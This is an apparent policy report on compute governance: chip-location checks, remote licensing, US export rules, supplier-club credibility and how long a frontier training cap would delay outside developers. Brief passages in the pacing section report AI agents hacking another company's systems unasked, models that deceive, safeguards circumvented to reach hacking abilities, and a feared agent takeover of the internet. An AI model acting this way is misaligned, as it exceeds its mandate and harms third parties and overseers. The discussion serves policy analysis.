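| Joint approval of each large run by several governments | Speculative | No prototype |

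Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. People who want strict limits on AI largely agree. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs but concede that the changes to hardware are not ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most other methods needed years of work. These researchers have a reason to present the technology as ready, which makes their doubts somewhat more credible.

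A location check works by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. The chip can be no farther away than:

signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds, it is at most about 400 kilometres away along the cable. From Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, a reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could check chip locations worldwide, for under $1 million over several years.

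The method's weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could have another machine near the server answer in the chip's place. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays. A year later, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of tracking.

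Location checks would help against smuggling but not against remote use. If a Chinese developer rents a processor in Malaysia, the processor will pass a location check because it is where its owner says it is. Inspectors need information about the computations a processor runs to find out what it is being used for.

Cloud companies already record who their customers are and how many chip-hours they use for billing. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and data traffic, and did so with 95% accuracy in research that Ansari cites, but nobody had systematically tested it against users trying to disguise their work. A developer can also split a training run among several cloud companies, so that each sees only part of it.

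Scher and Thiergart describe a more demanding method, in which a data centre declares all its work and inspectors rerun a sample to check that the results match. The work may be secret, so both sides need a computer that neither suspects of leaking it. They call this "a tall order". They warn that a government determined to cheat could spread training over many small sites, so inspectors might have to watch centres with as few as 5,000 chips.

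Counting calculations on the chip itself would avoid much of this. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that engineers use to find faults, but an owner could tamper with them. Secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough. If companies began in January 2027, the counters would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and 2035. By then China may be making its own immersion lithography machines in volume, though probably not EUV machines. The club cannot put counters in chips that China makes for itself, so if it starts late, fewer buyers may need its chips by the time the counters are in place.

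### Who would hold the off-switch?

Remote licensing would let authorities restrict chips after they are sold, at least for future chip models. Each chip would need a signed digital permit, which the authorities would renew every few weeks or months. Without renewal, the chip would slow down or stop. One design that Ansari describes cuts the chip to 1% of its normal performance.

A buyer would have good reason to refuse such a chip. Whoever controls the permits could shut down a country's data centres during a trade dispute unrelated to AI. A hacker who stole the signing keys could also shut them down. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, after American lawmakers called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any, and argued publicly that off-switches would help hackers. Beijing had an interest in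 promoting domestic chips and Nvidia in selling its own, but the fear is reasonable. Ansari himself considers remote disablement politically speculative because so many states would object to it.

One remedy is to share control among several governments, but the effect depends on the voting rule. If every government had to approve each renewal, any one of them could shut down a data centre by doing nothing. Requiring unanimous agreement to disable a chip would instead let a single friendly government protect a country that had broken the rules. A majority vote falls between the two, though the buyer may see little difference from control by one government if close allies hold most of the votes.

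A club could begin without off-switches. Registries, inspections and the threat to stop deliveries would deter a country that wanted more chips from breaking the rules, without giving the club power over hospitals or banks that used chips they already had.

### The American attempt of January 2025

A week before President Biden left office, his administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended American chip controls to the whole world. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes it as possibly the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history. It sorted countries into three tiers:

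- The United States and 18 close allies and partners could buy chips almost freely.
- Most other countries could buy limited numbers.
- China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost entirely shut out.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the limits for the middle tier. Each country could import the equivalent of 50,000 advanced processors, not counting purchases by specially approved companies. Orders of up to about 1,700 processors needed no licence and did not count towards the total, so the limits would have had little effect on most universities and hospitals.

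A government could double its limit to 100,000 processors by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. Companies could also earn larger allowances. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the rule created two kinds of approved buyer, both subject to strict security standards. Companies based in the top tier could get "universal" status, which let them build data centres around the world within set shares of their total capacity. Companies from the middle tier could get "national" status, which let each of them buy up to 320,000 processors over two years.

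The imaginary country that wanted 100,000 processors could therefore have bought them under an agreement with Washington or through an approved company. It would have had to show that it could protect the chips and any valuable models from theft and diversion, but it would not have had to assess the risks of its own training runs or let anyone test its models.

The rule's training-compute threshold served a different purpose. It restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ calculations or more. According to the copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), buyers using the exemption for allied countries also had to certify that they would get American permission before renting out the chips to train such models for companies based outside the top tier. The White House said one aim was "keeping frontier training at home". A middle-tier country could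 earn more chips by protecting them well, but its companies still faced restrictions on renting chips for frontier training, however safely they worked.

Allies objected to how the rule divided them. Only 10 of the 27 EU countries were in the top tier, and the European Commission said it was concerned about limits on the rest. Poland, a NATO member that hosts American troops, protested at being left out. Microsoft warned that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. The governments that control the main chokepoints had less reason to object because the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Germany were all in the top tier. Favouring the countries whose help Washington most needed made sense for a supplier club, but it did little to persuade other countries that the system was fair.

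The Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule, had given companies 120 days to comply, and a year for some of the security conditions. The Trump administration announced the repeal in May 2025, just before the main deadline. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the requirements due on 15 May and promised a replacement. One reason the bureau gave was that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The repeal shows that one government can quickly end such a system if it rests only on that government's regulations, but the rule was in force too briefly to show whether buyers would have met its conditions.

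### Would the system be fair to countries without chips?

Critics have complained for decades that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is unfair because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. Belfield accepts that critics could call a chip agreement unfair and arrogant for the same reason. He expects large buyers without strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent the agreement.

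A chip agreement could be fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because a country could earn access to chips through good behaviour, whereas it cannot become a recognised nuclear power that way. Trager and colleagues would also give states without frontier AI companies seats on the governing board. A few suppliers would still decide whether to start the system and could write its first rules. Complaints of unfairness would be much stronger if those suppliers did not follow the rules themselves.

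Unfairness can also make a limit less effective. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users move to smuggled chips and foreign providers that nobody monitors. The paper favours open models with safeguards built into the hardware, but predicts that if governments do restrict access, subsidising monitored cloud computing would keep more activity where auditors can see it. A supplier club could offer such access to countries still waiting for certification. Those countries could run AI systems for their hospitals or universities on computers in member countries, and the cloud company could refuse a training run above the threshold.

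### Would a rival believe the offer?

For China, fairness may matter less than whether the chips would actually arrive. A government has reason to comply if:

chance that access comes and lasts × value of access > cost of compliance

Suppose a country values foreign chips at 10 and the secrecy and freedom it would lose to inspections at 4. It should comply if it thinks the chance that complying will get it the chips is above 40%. If its own chips improve until foreign ones are worth only 6, the chance has to be above 67%, so the offer becomes less persuasive as the country catches up. A government that expects to be denied chips whatever it does puts the chance at zero and will reject inspections, however little it would lose from them.

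A rival has recent reasons to think it unlikely that its access to chips would depend on following AI safety rules. In 2018 the United States left a nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then allowed them again in July although Chinese AI policy had not changed.

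Friendly countries have had similar surprises. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain licences before letting any foreign person use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The models returned on 1 July. The episode concerned models rather than chips, but following the rules had not protected these allied users.

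Suppliers also make exceptions for friendly countries. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for full safeguards, although India had tested nuclear weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A rival could reasonably conclude that good relations matter more than compliance. Trager and colleagues' scheme could raise the same suspicion, because they expect certification to be necessary but probably not sufficient for chip exports.

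A club could make its promise more believable by publishing the conditions in advance and letting an agency that no single member controls decide whether they have been met. Members could commit to approve exports within a fixed time after the agency confirms this. The club could also deliver processors in stages, for example 10,000 after the first successful inspection and more after each later one, so that neither side would have to trust the other with much at once.

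Washington would have to bind itself to the conditions for conditional access to work, because American technology gives it a veto over chips made in Taiwan and South Korea. In December 2026, however, Congress was advancing the AI Overwatch Act, which would block Blackwell sales to China regardless of what China did about AI safety.

Even a believable offer might not stop China from developing its own chips. A country that has lost its foreign supply once will want to protect itself against losing it again, and the offer of H200s did not appear to slow China's push for domestic hardware. China could still accept inspections for some years in return for better chips than it can make. The club would learn about Chinese training runs during that time, but it would also supply some of the computing power for them.

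## Would the club restrain its own AI developers?

The 2023 understanding cost its members sales but placed no limits on their own AI companies. A limit on frontier AI would fall mainly on American companies, which lead the field and own most of its computing power. In 2023 the United States asked its allies to accept restrictions it had already imposed on American toolmakers, but it has no domestic limit on AI training that it could ask them to match.

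The AI companies affected would also have much more money at stake than ASML, which stands to lose up to $9 billion of sales under the MATCH Act. Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A valuation is not comparable with lost sales, but it suggests how hard investors might resist a rule that slowed these companies down.

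### The argument that a lead buys time

Supporters of denying China advanced chips argue that if the restrictions hold China back, American companies can spend longer on safety without falling behind. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

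Amodei built a plan around this idea in September 2026. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive people and act on their own, so researchers can now study such behaviour. He believes that if companies spent an extra year or two improving alignment before models reach critical capability levels, they could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

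Two developments changed Amodei's mind about the pace. AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. OpenAI had also disclosed in July that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over much of the internet.

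Under Amodei's plan, independent evaluators would work inside each AI company, democratic countries would limit the pace of development, and the United States would seek coordination with China while maintaining export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also asks Congress to pass the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. In response to worries about China, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

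The extra time a lead provides depends on its length and the rival's speed. Suppose American companies, at full speed, are 12 months from a dangerous level of capability, and Chinese companies are nine months behind them. China would reach that level in 21 months, so the Americans could take nine extra months without arriving second. If chip restrictions slowed Chinese progress to three-quarters of its normal speed, China would need 28 months, and the Americans could take 16 extra months.

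A nine-month lead is at the top of Wang's estimate for November 2026, and the other numbers are invented. On these assumptions, the lead alone is shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants, but the lead and effective restrictions together could provide that much time. Chinese companies might also slow down without further restrictions if American companies released fewer strong models for them to copy.

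Amodei's most concrete proposal would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days after developing it, and a government agency could extend the wait. Lifland reports an estimate that this rule, if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The United States could probably adopt the rule and keep part of its lead, but it would gain much less than a year of extra time.

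Lifland and his colleagues think no plausible lead is long enough to make AI safe. They would pause American AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If China refused a deal, they would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind, while trying to slow China down. They accept denial as a fallback but would not rely on it for safety.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to provide that advantage. The second question matters more for a supplier club. If the main danger is that AI escapes human control, an American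 lead reduces that danger only if American companies use the lead to develop AI more carefully.

### How developers have used a lead

The United States has often tried to extend its lead. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Washington sought both to slow China and to help American companies pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). On 29 September 2026, President Trump promised not to "stifle" AI. According to Basu, The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

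Some people who build the models have drawn the same conclusion about their employers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He said neither company was acting responsibly and both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition makes the risks worse but asks why the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to go public.

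Competition among American companies explains much of this behaviour, even if none of them is acting in bad faith. The leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that slows down for nine months may stay ahead of China but will fall behind its American competitors. They can use the national lead to slow down only if a rule or agreement binds all of them. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

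Companies have sometimes used a lead for caution. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a stronger model, in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023, when no competitor had a comparable model. Anthropic's delay of November 2026 is a rarer case because it held back training rather than release. According to a reader's comment under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

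Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders can't always tell when circumstances left it no choice. All of these delays lasted weeks or months, and the company could change its mind about each one.

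No government has yet used a national lead in AI to slow training at home. The history of nuclear weapons is a discouraging comparison. The United States was the only country that had them from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, but it kept building bombs while the talks failed, and it had more than a hundred by the time the Soviet Union tested its first.

### What members require of developers now

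The main rules in force or about to take effect deal mostly with disclosure, testing and release. The table relies on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for the New York law and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for the Illinois law.

| Rule | What large frontier developers must do | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Disclosure only |
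| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure only |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Disclosure and audits |
| US federal framework, 2026 | Let the government review new models, officially by choice | Can delay a release |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the largest models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Can keep a model off the EU market |
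| Japan's AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Cooperate with government policy, with no penalties | None |

None of these rules caps the compute in a training run or requires a government's permission to start one. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in Belfield's scheme. A developer that crosses the threshold has to publish and report more, but it can keep training. It does not have to report near misses, according to research cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026).

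The European rules are the strictest and already bind two of the supplier countries, the Netherlands and Germany. They could influence training indirectly, since a developer that wants European customers has to build a model that complies. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU, and found only 22% of the relevant provisions in binding law. Outside the EU, none imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. Schwab and colleagues also report Leicht's view that the EU has repeatedly delayed implementing its AI Act, and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile.

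Washington's arrangements are harder to assess because the main document is secret. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. It ruled out compulsory licensing, which Just Security argues would have required authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only.

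Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models, released in June, only to a few organisations that the government had vetted, according to RANE (2026). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This secrecy would be a serious problem for a supplier club, because the Netherlands and Japan could not match American rules they had not seen, or tell whether American companies were following them.

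The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is public but weak. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page pact in September. They agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu says it formalises self-regulation, though it leaves room for later laws. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

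Amodei's November proposals would go further than any of these rules. They would let the government block the release of a model, or frontier training inside a company, if either posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over its use, because nobody can yet measure the risks reliably. He would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure.

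### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against an American AI company, Anthropic. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models worldwide.

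Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get round the safeguards and use the models' hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models. On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, but said nothing about Fable 5. It ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referring to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands.

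The department cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows it to require licences for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the department's use of them novel in several ways:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
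- Its published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that using software remotely is not an export.
- It had never used concerns about particular countries' military intelligence to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world.

The remote-access bill then before the Senate suggests that lawmakers also thought the department lacked power over remote use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the department's authority. The department withdrew the letter after 18 days, which left the courts little time to decide.

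Washington can therefore stop the use of a frontier model within a day and without a new law, at least if the company complies. Its power over training is less certain. The letter controlled who could use two finished models, and American employees could have kept training others. A similar letter about a model still in training could slow the work because AI companies employ many foreign researchers, but it would not limit the size of the training run.

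The letter was also a poor model for a shared limit. The government did not publish it or explain what Anthropic had to fix. Some observers suspected that officials had singled the company out, because the Department of War had designated it a supply-chain risk in February. A club that wanted other countries to accept inspections would need to hold its own developers to published rules.

### Could allies withhold inputs from the United States?

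Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would have to stop sending chips to any country that failed its inspection. If that country were the United States, the other suppliers would have to cut off the club's strongest member.

America's allies control enough of the chip supply chain to do serious damage to American AI developers. If Taiwan and South Korea stopped deliveries of processors and memory, American data centres would soon have few new AI chips to install. A Dutch ban on exporting lithography machines to the United States would work more slowly, by preventing American chip factories from expanding. But the chips already in American data centres would keep running, and the United States has more of them than any other country.

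Some of the legal tools already exist. Dutch and Japanese equipment controls cover exports to the United States, though Japan's general licence lets exporters ship there without an individual review. Either government could tighten its controls on American buyers, but it would have to justify doing so on security grounds. An American court or trade official would surely challenge the claim that a training run in the United States threatens Dutch or Japanese security.

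American parts make such a threat dangerous to carry out. Washington could answer a Dutch ban by blocking exports of the EUV light sources that ASML builds in San Diego. ASML would then be unable to supply new EUV machines to anyone, including the American chipmakers that need them. TSMC depends on American tools and design software, and a Taiwanese ban would also cut off its best customers, since North American companies provided about 70% of its revenue in 2024.

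The allies also rely on the United States for their defence. Japan and South Korea host tens of thousands of American troops, the Netherlands belongs to NATO, and Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States and hopes for American help if China attacks. Taiwan supplies the input whose loss would hurt American developers fastest, but it is probably the least able to risk withholding it.

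Washington could also retaliate by cutting off access to its AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the June withdrawal that a producing country can do this within days, even to allies. They argue that access is becoming part of national cyber defence, because frontier models can find security flaws faster than organisations can fix them. An ally that withheld memory chips or chipmaking machines might lose the models its banks and hospitals use to find those flaws.

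A threat to cut off supply completely is therefore hard to believe. The allies have more usable leverage in enforcing controls on China. Washington needs Dutch and Japanese officials to investigate illegal sales and share what they know about buyers. The allies could offer to do this more thoroughly if the United States adopted binding limits on its own developers. They would give up little by making this offer, and they could keep supplying American companies. But when Dutch ministers objected to the MATCH Act in 2026, they talked about sovereignty and ASML's business and did not bring up American training runs.

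### What middle powers have proposed

In AI policy, "middle powers" are influential countries that have no frontier developer. Woodward and Rogoyski advise them to secure their own supply of AI, for example by negotiating guarantees of access, running models on domestic computers, keeping open-weight models as a backup, and pooling resources with neighbours. These measures would make it harder for Washington to punish an ally by withdrawing models, but they would not limit how American companies train their models. Many of the best open-weight models also come from China, which makes them a weaker backup.

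Schwab and colleagues think that middle powers acting individually cannot write binding treaties to constrain the frontier companies. They think these countries can help build the machinery that such treaties would need, and argue that governments can close gaps in their own laws before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. Leicht is more sceptical. He thinks no international instrument can bind a US government that treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity, so middle powers should concentrate on how people and companies use AI.

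Europe may have more influence over training by controlling access to its customers than by controlling access to lithography machines. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how far this influence extends. A developer can often sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe, in which case European rules change little elsewhere. But if the rules require changes to the model itself, building a separate European version may cost more than applying the changes worldwide. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI could lead developers to apply changes worldwide because its safety measures apply to the model rather than to each product built on it.

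## How long would a limit on frontier training hold outside the club?

If the members of a supplier club capped the size of training runs at home and refused chips to any state that wouldn't adopt the cap, developers in those states could still use the chips they own, buy some made domestically, and keep improving their methods. Based on late-2026 figures, a Chinese developer would probably match today's best American models within 8 to 14 months. It could take about three years if scarce chips and the leaders' pause also slowed research, or almost no time if someone copied a finished model.

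### Why delay matters more than average leakage

If 5% of the emissions that a carbon tax prevents reappear in other countries, the climate still gets 95% of the benefit, because the harm depends on total emissions. Dangerous AI models may be different, because one model that can help a novice build a biological weapon could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If so, a cap that stops 95% of frontier training only postpones the danger until the other 5% produces such a model, and the size of the largest training run outside the club matters far more than the amount of training that has moved abroad.

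The risk also grows with the number of projects outside the club. If one project has a 10% chance of producing a dangerous model in a given year, there is a 90% chance that the year passes without one. With ten such projects, each independent of the others, that chance falls to 35%.

How long the delay needs to be depends on what the time is for. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think the work could take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused without any agreement, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

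### A simple model of the delay

The delay depends on three numbers:

- R is the size of the cap divided by the size of the largest run outside the club.
- g is the factor by which the largest outside run grows each year.
- a is the factor by which algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and better data, cuts the compute needed for a given capability each year.

An outside developer's progress is equivalent to multiplying its compute by g × a every year. It therefore matches a model trained at the cap, using the methods available when the cap began, after:

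ln(R) ÷ (ln g + ln a) years

The following illustrations assume that the largest outside run is a tenth of the cap, so R is 10.

| Yearly growth in outside compute | Delay if a = 3 | Delay if a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| g = 3 | 1.0 year | 0.68 years |
| g = 1.5 | 1.5 years | 0.85 years |
| g = 1 (no growth) | 2.1 years | 1.0 year |

Even a developer that never gets another chip catches up in a year or two. This delay is proportional to the logarithm of the head start, R, so raising R from 10 to 100 only doubles it.

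Algorithms also improve inside the club. Suppose a dangerous model would take ten times the permitted compute with today's methods. If a is 10, so that the compute needed falls tenfold each year, a member's own developer could build the model after a year without breaking the cap. Members would have to lower the cap every year or restrict research as well. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

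### How fast do algorithms improve?

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At R = 10 and g = 1.5, the delay would be 18 months at the slowest of those rates and six months at the fastest.

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They looked at models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months. They did not count post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

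The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. On a weighted average of these lines, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of almost 60 a year, while the median was 16. As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family released seven and a half months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the compute, equivalent to a factor of 40 a year.

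The two studies differ in method as well as date. Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly followers reproduce what a leader has already done. Followers can train on the leader's outputs, but Scher counted only the compute for the follower's own training run. Scher also used benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training for the tests.

Estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given performance falls can be very unreliable when they are based on lines through a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 244 million in a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got estimates from 2 to 400 times a year with a similar method and preferred a statistical model that gave 6.

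| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, without distilled models | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho | Judgement covering all stages of training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | Catch-up, including distilled models | 20 | 2 to 200 |

The third row is from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026), which reviews the other three estimates and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Ho reports one criticism that an earlier paper assumed every company had equally good methods at any given time, so the true rate could be up to nine times slower than that paper found.

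Price data also support the estimate that algorithms become several times more efficient each year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of achieving a given benchmark result fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after removing the effects of cheaper chips and competition.

A critic who thought Scher's method unreliable still forecast that the compute needed to reach one score would fall about thirteenfold in the following year. The catch-up rate is more relevant for a club trying to hold back followers, at least until the followers reach the leaders' level.

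### The delay on 2026 figures

Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, so any estimate of R is indirect. The United States has seven to nine times as much AI compute as China. If each country's largest runs are proportional to its total compute, and the members cap training at the size of today's largest American runs, R is about 8.

The growth rate, g, depends on how well the club enforces its rules. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. By ChinaTalk's count, China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in spring 2026, excluding chips its companies rented abroad, which the club would cut off. Chinese chipmakers had been adding about 400,000 a year, which gives a g of about 1.2. If smugglers also kept bringing in 480,000 a year, as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025, g would be about 1.5.

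| Chip supply outside the club | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open market (g = 3.3) | 11 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| Denial, with smuggling (g = 1.5) | 17 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Denial, without smuggling (g = 1.2) | 19 months | 10 months | 6 months |

The difference between the first and last rows is the time that denying chips would add. It is eight months if algorithms improve slowly, three months if they improve tenfold a year, and about one month at Barnett's upper figure.

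China's actual lag offers a rough test of these numbers. Its best models trail American ones by six to nine months. With R at 8 and g at 3.3, the formula gives that lag if a is between about 5 and 19, which fits Ho's estimate of 10. With the same values of a, full denial would lengthen the lag to between 8 and 14 months. This test depends on the guess about R. If Chinese companies already train models with more compute than their country's total suggests, algorithms must be improving more slowly than these values of a imply.

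A cap at 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law, would hold for much less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, which would make R about 25. But that model is nearly two years old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If Chinese runs kept pace, the largest are now close to 10²⁶, and R is close to 1.

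### What happens to research when chips are scarce

The formula treats compute and algorithms as separate, but developers need chips to find and test better algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. They attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they measured (on a logarithmic scale) to changes that help more as runs get bigger. A developer whose compute does not grow would miss most of those gains.

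Their largest experiments used 10¹⁸ calculations, and they extended the results to 10²³, so the conclusion may not hold at the frontier. Other work supports it, though. Researchers at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and found that developers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and confirm the biggest ones.

Improving training data may take fewer chips than improving model designs and training methods. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each combination of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. A company can test a new way of filtering text in a small run, so a chip shortage would not stop progress on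 data. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that much research on model design served to make very large runs possible.

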